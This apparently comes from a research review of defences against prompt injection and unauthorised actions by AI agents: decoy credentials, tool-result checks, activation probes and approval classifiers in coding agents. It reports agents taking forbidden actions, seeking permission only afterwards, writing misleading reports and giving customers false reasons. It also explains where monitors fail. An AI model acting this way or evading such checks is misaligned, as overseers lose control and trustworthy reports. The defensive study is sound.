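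*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) tested whether a planted credential could also cut off an intruder automatically. The experiment used attacking agents, which were models assigned to take protected records from a test server. A hijacked assistant, by contrast, starts with a legitimate task and often already has the access an attacker wants, so it may have no reason to look for a credential.

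In two exploratory sessions, decoys that the attacker could avoid had no effect. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoy files and pages, found a real key that the server was leaking, and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters, giving it the address of the leak.

| Server | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
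|---|---|---|
| Leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak. The fake key let the server identify and block the attacker, but the high rate depended on putting the key exactly where the agent had been told to look. In a separate test on Google Cloud, a login to a decoy service caused the server to refuse the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

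In the trial most relevant to assistants, a legitimate agent had a valid key in its prompt but fetched the fake one, used it and lost its access. This was one run with a small model, but it contradicts the assumption that harmless work never touches a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends easily reversible responses, such as the experiment's 15-minute block.

### Reading a tool result on its own

An isolated reading test needs no bait. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, propose one called CheckTool, based on the idea that a document should not cause a tool call by itself:

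1. The software shows the tool result to a model without the user's request and watches for a tool call.
2. If the model proposes none, the result goes to the agent unchanged.
3. If the model proposes one, the software either rejects the result or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call.
4. After a removal, the agent receives the cleaned text.

MELON's masked run is similar, but MELON raises an alarm only if the agent proposes a matching call in its real run. CheckTool treats any call as suspicious, so it can act before the agent has read the text, but it has more opportunities for false alarms.

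Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, both alone and followed by a second step, ParseData. In ParseData, the model specifies what data a tool should return and in what format, then extracts only that data from the result. The attack columns show results for the strongest of three attacks.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
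| gpt-oss-120b, no defence | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| gpt-oss-120b, CheckTool | 53.61% | 53.32% | 2.42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, CheckTool and ParseData | 44.33% | 49.84% | 0.32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no defence | 49.48% | 35.09% | 22.23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CheckTool | 32.99% | 35.09% | 2.32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CheckTool and ParseData | 27.84% | 30.98% | 0.21% |
| Qwen3-32B, no defence | 83.51% | 65.96% | 29.82% |
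| Qwen3-32B, CheckTool | 42.27% | 57.85% | 2.11% |
| Qwen3-32B, CheckTool and ParseData | 37.11% | 49.32% | 0.00% |

CheckTool alone stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it halved the number of harmless tasks that Qwen3-32B completed. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted something the task needed. The unaltered bill, which also set off MELON, could lose its account number this way.

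Qwen3-32B completed more tasks under attack than without one, perhaps partly because the mix of tasks differed. The percentages are consistent with the enlarged AgentDojo, where office work makes up 59% of attacked cases but only 41% of harmless tasks. CheckTool may interfere less with office work.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CheckTool can miss a false value in a tool call the user wanted. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, CheckTool can miss a planted email address for that doctor.

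### Turning an alarm into a stop

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes the standard way to end a run in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A guardrail is a function that inspects an input, an output or a tool call. If its result marks a tripwire as triggered, the software running the agent throws an error and halts execution.

Where the developer attaches the guardrail matters for poisoned retrieval. Input guardrails check the user's initial message and output guardrails check the final answer, so neither sees a bill that the agent opens halfway through. Tool guardrails run before or after each call to a particular tool, and can allow it, reject it with a message or throw the error. A developer could use them for all three tripwires:

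- For a decoy tool, a guardrail throws the error before every call.
- For a planted credential, a guardrail on each tool that sends data out searches the arguments for the fake string.
- For CheckTool, a guardrail tests each result after the tool runs and before the agent reads it.

Tool guardrails don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files, so these tools need separate checks.

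Input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, which saves time but lets the agent act before the check finishes. If the check takes two seconds and the agent makes a payment after one, the tripwire ends the run but doesn't reverse the payment. In blocking mode, the agent doesn't start until the check passes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

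OpenAI also offers a separate Guardrails library. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a tripwire raises an error by default when it fires, but developers can suppress the error and handle the alarm themselves. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail itself fails, for instance because of an invalid model name, the library by default reports that the tripwire did not fire, and the agent continues. Defenders may want to use the strict setting, which raises an error instead.

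The other default rejects a tool call that violates a guardrail but lets the agent continue. That is reasonable for CheckTool, which often raises false alarms. After a decoy call, however, this default leaves the text that misled the agent in its input. Halting the run is safer, and a person can then decide what to revoke and what to preserve. Even a halt may come too late, because an agent can email a file to an attacker several steps before it uses a decoy.

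## Reading unauthorised actions from a model's internal activity

A tripwire reacts to what an agent proposes or does. A defender who runs the model can check earlier by examining the numbers the model computes before it writes a tool call.

### Activations and linear readouts

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at every layer before it chooses the next token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to human readers.

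A linear readout, also called a probe, turns the list into a single score. It multiplies each number h by a fixed weight w, adds the products together and adds a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The weights come from labelled examples. Suppose researchers have recorded activations before many unauthorised actions and many authorised ones. The first number in the list averages 0.9 before unauthorised actions and 0.5 before authorised ones, and the second averages 0.7 and 0.3. Both gaps are 0.4, but the second number is noisier, with a variance of 0.16 within each group compared with 0.04 for the first. If the two numbers vary independently, the standard method divides each gap by the variance, which gives weights of 10 and 2.5. A constant of −8.25 puts zero halfway between the two groups. A new action with values 0.8 and 0.4 then scores 8 + 1 − 8.25 = 0.75, which is above zero and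 so on the unauthorised side.

Real lists of activations have thousands of numbers, and the method also corrects for numbers that rise and fall together. The arithmetic takes microseconds because the model has already computed the activations. But the readout learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if all the unauthorised examples involve deleting files, it may simply detect deletion.

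TaskTracker, from *Get my drift?* (2024), applied the idea to retrieved text. It records the model's activations after the model has processed only the user's task, and again after the model has processed the task with the retrieved text. A classifier then checks the difference for signs that the text has introduced another task. This method would probably miss a bill with an altered account number, because the bill introduces no other task.

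### Two versions of the same task

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested whether activations reveal that an agent is about to exceed its authority. They built a benchmark, CAPE-Bench, from 24 templates for tasks such as data exports, access grants and backups. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact. In one template, a user wants the company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month, which the agent could achieve by stopping a development cluster. In the unauthorised version, according to the cluster's record, another team has reserved it and nobody may stop it. In the authorised version, the agent may stop it. The tools are simulated and carry out the agent's commands in both versions.

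The researchers ran four open-weight models: Gemma-4-26B, gpt-oss-20b, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-27B. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. After reading the deciding fact, Gemma-4 took the forbidden action in 13% of runs, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%.

The readout uses activations from the end of the agent's reasoning, just before the tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues trained it to distinguish violations from two kinds of harmless action. The first was the same critical action when it was authorised, so the readout couldn't succeed just by recognising that the agent was about to stop a cluster. The second was everything else agents did on the same tasks, which made it harder to succeed by detecting only that a prohibition existed. This matters because internal monitors tend to detect the situation more than the action, as Zendel and colleagues point out.

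The researchers set the alarm threshold at the score that 10% of authorised critical actions in the development tasks exceeded. On new tasks, the readout flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of authorised critical actions. At these rates, most alarms would be false where violations are rare, so an alarm shouldn't simply stop the agent.

The readout also can't identify an unauthorised action before the agent has read the fact that determines whether the action is authorised. Until then the two versions are identical, so no monitor can tell them apart, and the measured accuracy was no better than chance. The same limit applies when an agent pays a bill with an altered account number, because nothing it has read shows that the payment is wrong.

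### Comparison with monitors that read text

Fayyazi and colleagues compared the readout with two monitors that read text. One was a classifier trained on the words in everything the agent had seen and written. The other was Qwen3.8, which judged the history and the agent's reasoning without special training.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

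| Moment and comparison | Readout | Text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the tool call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the tool call, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the tool call, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

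Both text monitors came close to or exceeded the study's main figure of 0.941. Qwen3.8 judged only about a third of the cases, and on those it scored 0.022 higher than the readout.

The third row is the hardest and most relevant test because only the permission differs. Both text monitors did better than the readout there, presumably because they can read the permission in the agent's input. The text classifier also led two actions before the violation, 0.714 to 0.660. The readout led just after the agent read the deciding fact, but its score of 0.580 was barely better than guessing.

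The paper's abstract says that the readout beats monitors of written reasoning when the agent is under pressure to hide that reasoning. This holds for predicting whether the agent's final report will be false, but under the same pressure the monitor flagged more of the turns in which the agent took an unauthorised action (96%, compared with 85% for the readout).

The readout's main advantage is speed. A call to the monitor took 33 seconds, longer than most of the agents' own turns. Scoring an action with the readout took less than a tenth of a second, including an extra pass through the model to collect the activations. A defender could therefore run the readout on every action and send only the flagged ones to a slower check.

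### Regenerating first, then asking

The study's response to an alarm starts with something cheap and involves an approver only if the alarm recurs:

1. The agent writes its reasoning and proposes a tool call. The software computes the readout's score before the call runs.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the call runs.
3. At the first flag in a run, the software discards the turn and has the model write it again while steering it. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at five layers, to push the model away from the violation.
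4. At every later flag, the software asks an approver about the proposed call before running it. If the approver refuses, the software blocks the call and tells the agent.

To compute the steering vector, the researchers sampled several continuations from the same point in a run. They averaged the activations of the continuations that avoided the violation and subtracted the average for those that committed it. Because the continuations share a starting point, the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the task.

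Fayyazi and colleagues tested the policy on each model with 100 unauthorised and 200 authorised cases. They restarted each case just before the critical action and followed it for 12 more turns.

| Model | Violations without the policy | Violations with it | Authorised work completed without it | Authorised work completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
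| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The violation rates without the policy are high because the unauthorised cases restart at points where the agent had already committed a violation. Gemma-4's rate was 13% in ordinary runs, compared with 70% in these cases.

Simpler versions worked less well. Steering a single flagged turn cut Gemma-4's violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but the agent committed 70% of the prevented violations over the next six turns. A one-turn test would not have detected these later violations. Steering at every flag cut Gemma-4's violations from 68% to 15%, but also reduced completed authorised work from 100% to 94%. Adding the approver removed that loss, with about one question for every eight authorised runs.

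Under this policy, the call rewritten after the first flag runs without a second check. This gap probably explains much of the poor result for gpt-oss, which still committed the violation in 51% of cases at the steered turn. An irreversible payment should go straight to the approver instead.

The approver in these tests was also close to ideal, since it was a program that applied the correct permission rule for each task. When the researchers gave the recorded questions to Qwen3.8 instead, it agreed with the program on only 61% of them. It approved no harmful actions but refused many legitimate ones, because it was instructed to refuse when the authorisation was unclear. Letting it pass unclear cases to a person largely solved this, and it then passed on about a quarter of the questions. However, Qwen3.8 reads the same tool results as the agent, so a forged approval in a retrieved document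 could mislead both, which the study didn't test.

### Asking for permission afterwards

Some agents asked for permission only after they had acted. In one run of the cloud task, Muse stopped the reserved cluster, then requested permission to stop it as though it were still running. The owner refused. In its report, Muse told the user that the request had been denied and that the bill therefore couldn't come down, although the cluster had already stopped.

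In another run, Gemma-4 produced a more misleading record. It stopped a reserved cluster and a production cluster, then requested and received approval for both. Its report listed the approvals and their ticket numbers before the stops, which implied that permission had come first. The tickets were genuine, so an investigator could find the problem only by comparing the times of the approvals and the actions in a log kept outside the model.

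Across 1,081 violations by three models, reports were false in 70% of cases where the agent had asked for permission afterwards and 8% where it hadn't. Pooling the models exaggerates this gap, because Muse asked afterwards far more often than the others and about 70% of its reports were false whether it asked or not. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request, down from almost nine times in the pooled data. A late request is a useful warning sign with Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, but it adds little with Muse.

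Measures aimed at the report itself had mixed results. Giving the agent the true log of its actions before it wrote its report only cut false reports after late requests from 80% to 71%. A form for listing evidence and limitations helped Muse but raised gpt-oss's false reports from 16% to 42%. In one case, gpt-oss used a colleague's personal access token and didn't mention in its first report whose token it was. When asked about limitations on the form, it wrote that no step had encountered a policy violation.

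Preventing the violation worked better. With the regenerate-then-ask policy, the share of restarted runs ending in a misreported violation fell from 9.6% to 1.1% across Gemma-4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8.

### False reasons given before a violation

Fayyazi and colleagues also looked for invented permission in published transcripts from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, all of which were old by late 2026. The researchers checked 894 actions that changed a booking against the airline's policy.

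Before 26% of the 227 actions that broke the policy, the agent told the customer something false that made the action look permitted. It did not do this before any of the 667 permitted actions. The researchers estimate that the true share for the policy-breaking actions is about 40%, because their judge missed some false statements. In one transcript, Claude told a customer that a three-day-old booking had been made within the last 24 hours, then cancelled it with a full refund that the policy didn't allow.

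The zero is less surprising given that an agent has little need for a false reason when a true one is available. The transcripts don't show whether the agent was deceiving the customer or had the date wrong. Either way, software should check the stated reason against the record, and comparing two dates would have been enough to block that refund. The same check is needed for the approvals that coding agents have invented in real work.

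The readout had an AUROC of 0.59 on these transcripts, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The researchers had no access to the original models' activations, so they had Qwen3.8 read each transcript and scored Qwen3.8's activations instead.

They then put open models at the same decision points. On the development cases, gpt-oss repeated 40% of the violations and Gemma-4 repeated 15%. In a later test on fresh cases, the readout and steering made no difference. These agents seem to have broken the policy because they hadn't checked it, so their activations contained no sign that the action was forbidden. When the history included a policy check with the answer "not allowed", both models repeated none of the 99 violations.

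### Planted instructions on AgentDojo

The readout has the same limitation with planted text. Fayyazi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with an injected instruction signed in the user's name. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless calls, it flagged 7% of injected calls with gpt-oss and 9% with Gemma-4, so it was useless as a detector. The agents had mistaken the planted text for a request from the user. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the readout tracks whether the agent treats an action as authorised, but not where the authorisation came from. A fabricated approval that convinces the agent could therefore make the readout less likely to flag the action.

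The researchers then retrained the readout on tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks. The harmless examples included calls by agents that had read an injection and ignored it, so the readout had to detect whether an agent was obeying an injection, not just whether it had read one. The retrained readout flagged 88–89% of injected calls at the same false positive rate. On 68 new tasks, with the steering unchanged, the attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 5.7% with Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% with gpt-oss. The completion rate for harmless tasks barely changed.

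The effect is modest for a detector that catches nearly nine in ten injected calls, partly because steering changed the proposed action in only 79% of flagged cases with Gemma-4 and 73% with gpt-oss. The planted text also stayed in the agent's input. This test had no approver. Holding the flagged calls for someone to check would probably have stopped more attacks, but it would have required many checks with gpt-oss, since the readout flagged 16% of its actions.

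Far fewer attacks succeeded against MELON and AgentSentry in their own AgentDojo tests, but those tests used different models. Fayyazi and colleagues used only one standard attack and didn't test an attacker who adapts to the readout or a model trained to evade it.

### Access and transfer between models

Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its activations, so they depend on the provider to run a readout on the agent's own model. They could instead have a second, open model read the transcript and apply a readout to that model's activations. This method reached an AUROC of 0.86 for gpt-oss when Qwen3.8 was the reader. But it reached only 0.59 on the airline transcripts, so success with one agent is weak evidence that the method will work with another.

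Readouts don't transfer automatically between models, because each model has its own activations. Fayyazi and colleagues fitted a separate readout for each of their four models. Readouts are also less accurate on kinds of task that were not in their training data. When the researchers left one of the benchmark's eight categories out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC for distinguishing an unauthorised action from the same action when authorised fell from 0.90 to 0.81. For rules about spending and service limits, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

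### Typing errors and unfamiliar text

Small changes in wording can disturb a readout even when the meaning stays the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious messages, including prompt injections, from harmless ones. The probe read the activations only at the end of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or changing a question mark to a full stop.

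An error sharply changes the activations at the token where it occurs. In three models, it rotated the activation vector by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to errors near the end of a message. The table shows the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate, with two possible remedies.

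| Probe | Recall on clean text | Recall with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same, trained on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads the end of a fixed 30-token passage added after the message | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The added passage works because it moves the reading point away from the errors. Reading every token in the message also reduced the loss to half a percentage point or less, but this is less reliable when the errors are spread throughout the message. With an error in every second word, a probe that averaged all the tokens equally lost 16.8 points of recall, while one with learned token weights lost 3.8.

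The readout in *The Agent Knew* uses activations from the agent's own reasoning, which usually comes well after the retrieved text. Typing errors in that text should therefore have little direct effect on the readout, but neither study tested this.

Unfamiliar text reduced the probes' accuracy more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even with no typing errors added. On the left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the single-token probe's recall was 38.9% at a 1% false positive rate. A defender who relied on the 97.4% figure would miss far more attacks than expected, so an organisation needs to test both the threshold and the recall on its own documents.

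### Use in production

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many AI monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors it runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

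Readouts may still be worth developing because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The text monitors in *The Agent Knew* did well largely because the agents had written down their plans. Those monitors will lose their main evidence if agents stop doing this. It is unclear how much better a readout would do, since the 0.94 also came from agents that had just written out their reasoning.

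## Automatic approval checks in coding agents

Customers who can't see a model's activations can still check what the model proposes to do. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now include such a check. Both used to rely on the user to approve risky steps, such as shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs or delete files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a preview for teams. In August 2026 it became the default for individual and team subscribers, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

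### Approval fatigue

People who answer similar prompts all day tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user approves 97%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but a plan can be unsuitable for many reasons unrelated to danger.

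Many people avoid the prompts altogether, which is more telling. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, such rules allowed any command. For another 43%, they covered a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

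If planted text leads an agent to propose a harmful command, an approval prompt protects only the users who read it, and no prompt appears if a broad rule already allows the command. An automatic check should therefore be compared with what users actually do.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as it stood in March 2026:

1. Probe. Before a tool result reaches the agent, a probe scans it for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, the software adds a warning telling the agent to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for.
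2. Sorting. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, run without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier.
3. First stage. The classifier, a language model, gives a one-word verdict on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. Second stage. If the first stage flags the action, the model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides. Only this verdict can block the action.
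5. Denial. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around it. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The probe warns the agent but leaves the suspect text in place, so it works only if the agent heeds the warning. This also means a false alarm removes nothing from the document, whereas AgentSentry's cleaning can delete a detail the task needs.

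The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out tool results and the agent's prose. The classifier therefore doesn't receive a retrieved document's planted claim that finance has signed off, or the agent's assurance that the user has already agreed. The approver model that Fayyazi and colleagues tested lacked this protection.

The missing text also makes some checks impossible. When an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a listing or made it up. It also can't distinguish a payment based on the unaltered bill from one based on the forged bill, because it never receives the bill.

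Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the tool results and the agent's prose made it worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since added software checks that give the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also reports whether an upload's destination is public or private. Because the software collects these facts directly, the classifier doesn't have to rely on a retrieved document for them. Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked the classifier.

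By late November the classifier also received CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions often stored alongside a project's code. Anyone who can edit that file can add text to the classifier's input, so an organisation should review changes to it at least as carefully as changes to the code.

When an agent delegates work to another agent, the first agent's instructions appear where the user's message would normally be, so any task they contain looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the software attaches a warning to the results but still delivers them.

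Returning control to a human also requires someone to be present. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit on denials. According to the November documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A developer who wants unattended runs to stop at the limit needs to arrange that separately.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained real, harmless tool calls by its own employees. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. For the third, Anthropic generated artificial attempts to send private data out.

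| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use. In a session of 200 reviewed, harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, while the two stages together would block fewer than one on average. However, the second stage also allows some of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

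The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set is small because each case required a real agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. It includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it probably omits less noticeable ones. These cases don't directly measure poisoned retrieval, because an overeager agent misjudges what its user wants when no attacker is involved.

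The limit of three denials in a row doesn't make up for a 17% miss rate. If an agent attempts a dangerous action three times and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks an action once will tend to block similar ones.

Denials in everyday use are hard to interpret because some may be false positives. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false denial, so the Gusto figure could arise even if no actions were dangerous.

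### Real approvals stretched too far

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that as permission for the new one.

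As with the December bill, the user's approval is real but doesn't cover the action. Stripping out retrieved text can't prevent this error, because the approval is in the user's own messages, which the classifier is supposed to check. A poisoned document therefore doesn't have to contain a forged approval. If the action it prompts resembles something the user has allowed, the real approval may be enough to get it past the classifier.

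Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The November documentation defines consent narrowly. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch (a separate line of work in the code) the agent may overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission, and some blocks can't be lifted by any approval in the conversation. These rules are sensible, but a model still decides whether a sentence satisfies them, and that judgement went wrong in March.

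If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost when the conversation grows too long and the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the software enforces regardless of what the conversation contains.

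### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of how auto mode handles unclear permissions. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and ran them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each simulated environment held items that the user had authorised the agent to change and similar ones that belonged to other people or tickets. Fixed rules determined which items were authorised. The agent made or attempted 253 changes.

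| Changes | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The middle row is the most worrying because the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised changes it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall it did no better than blocking at random. Results varied by task. For job cancellations, auto mode stopped 47% of unauthorised changes and 11% of authorised ones, which is a useful distinction. For service restarts, it often blocked legitimate restarts in live systems, and the agent's repeated attempts added to the number of blocks.

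The classifier probably did poorly because it never receives the listing that shows who owns each item. Ji and colleagues suspect that it judges by the size of the operation instead, since it missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The confidence intervals for the two figures overlap (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%), although the paper states that they don't, and the mix of tasks also differed.

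The file edits show a different weakness. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data, which had the same effect. Auto mode lets edits inside the project folder run without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and undo them later. That is reasonable for source code but much less so for a file that controls a live system. Auto mode still exempted most such edits in late November. Organisations can keep files that control live systems outside the project folder, or write a rule that requires a prompt before the agent changes them.

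Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is rare in ordinary work. They ran each request once, on simulated tools. A Claude model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels sampled. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study doesn't cover planted text, but it is relevant to poisoned retrieval because an attacker's target can look just as ordinary as the right one.

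### People compared with the classifier

The August announcement directly compared auto mode with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

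Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the number of commands that auto mode and the testers both allowed, and the number they both refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having these testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 it missed. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

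This is good evidence for approval fatigue, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid, which gave them a reason to work quickly. The study also didn't test how the testers or the classifier would handle harder cases. Its commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the session, so presumably nothing the user had said seemed to authorize them, whereas the misses in March came from actions that seemed to follow from something the user had said. Because every substituted command was dangerous, the study also couldn't measure how many safe ones the testers or the classifier would have refused.

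Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

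In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a permitted folder and run local commands without network access. It has to ask before doing anything else. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

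The main difference from auto mode is what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, so it could find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation, which auto mode's classifier can't do from the command alone. However, planted text can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own attack tests found cases in which the reviewer was misled into approving a command.

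The extra information doesn't help with the forged bill, since the payment matches the account number printed there.

Auto-review also checks fewer actions than auto mode because it doesn't check those inside the sandbox. If a live system's control file were in the permitted folder, a change to it would pass without review, as happened in Ji and colleagues' test.

OpenAI measured these results with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer:

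| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three attack types | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all attack types | 90.2% denied |
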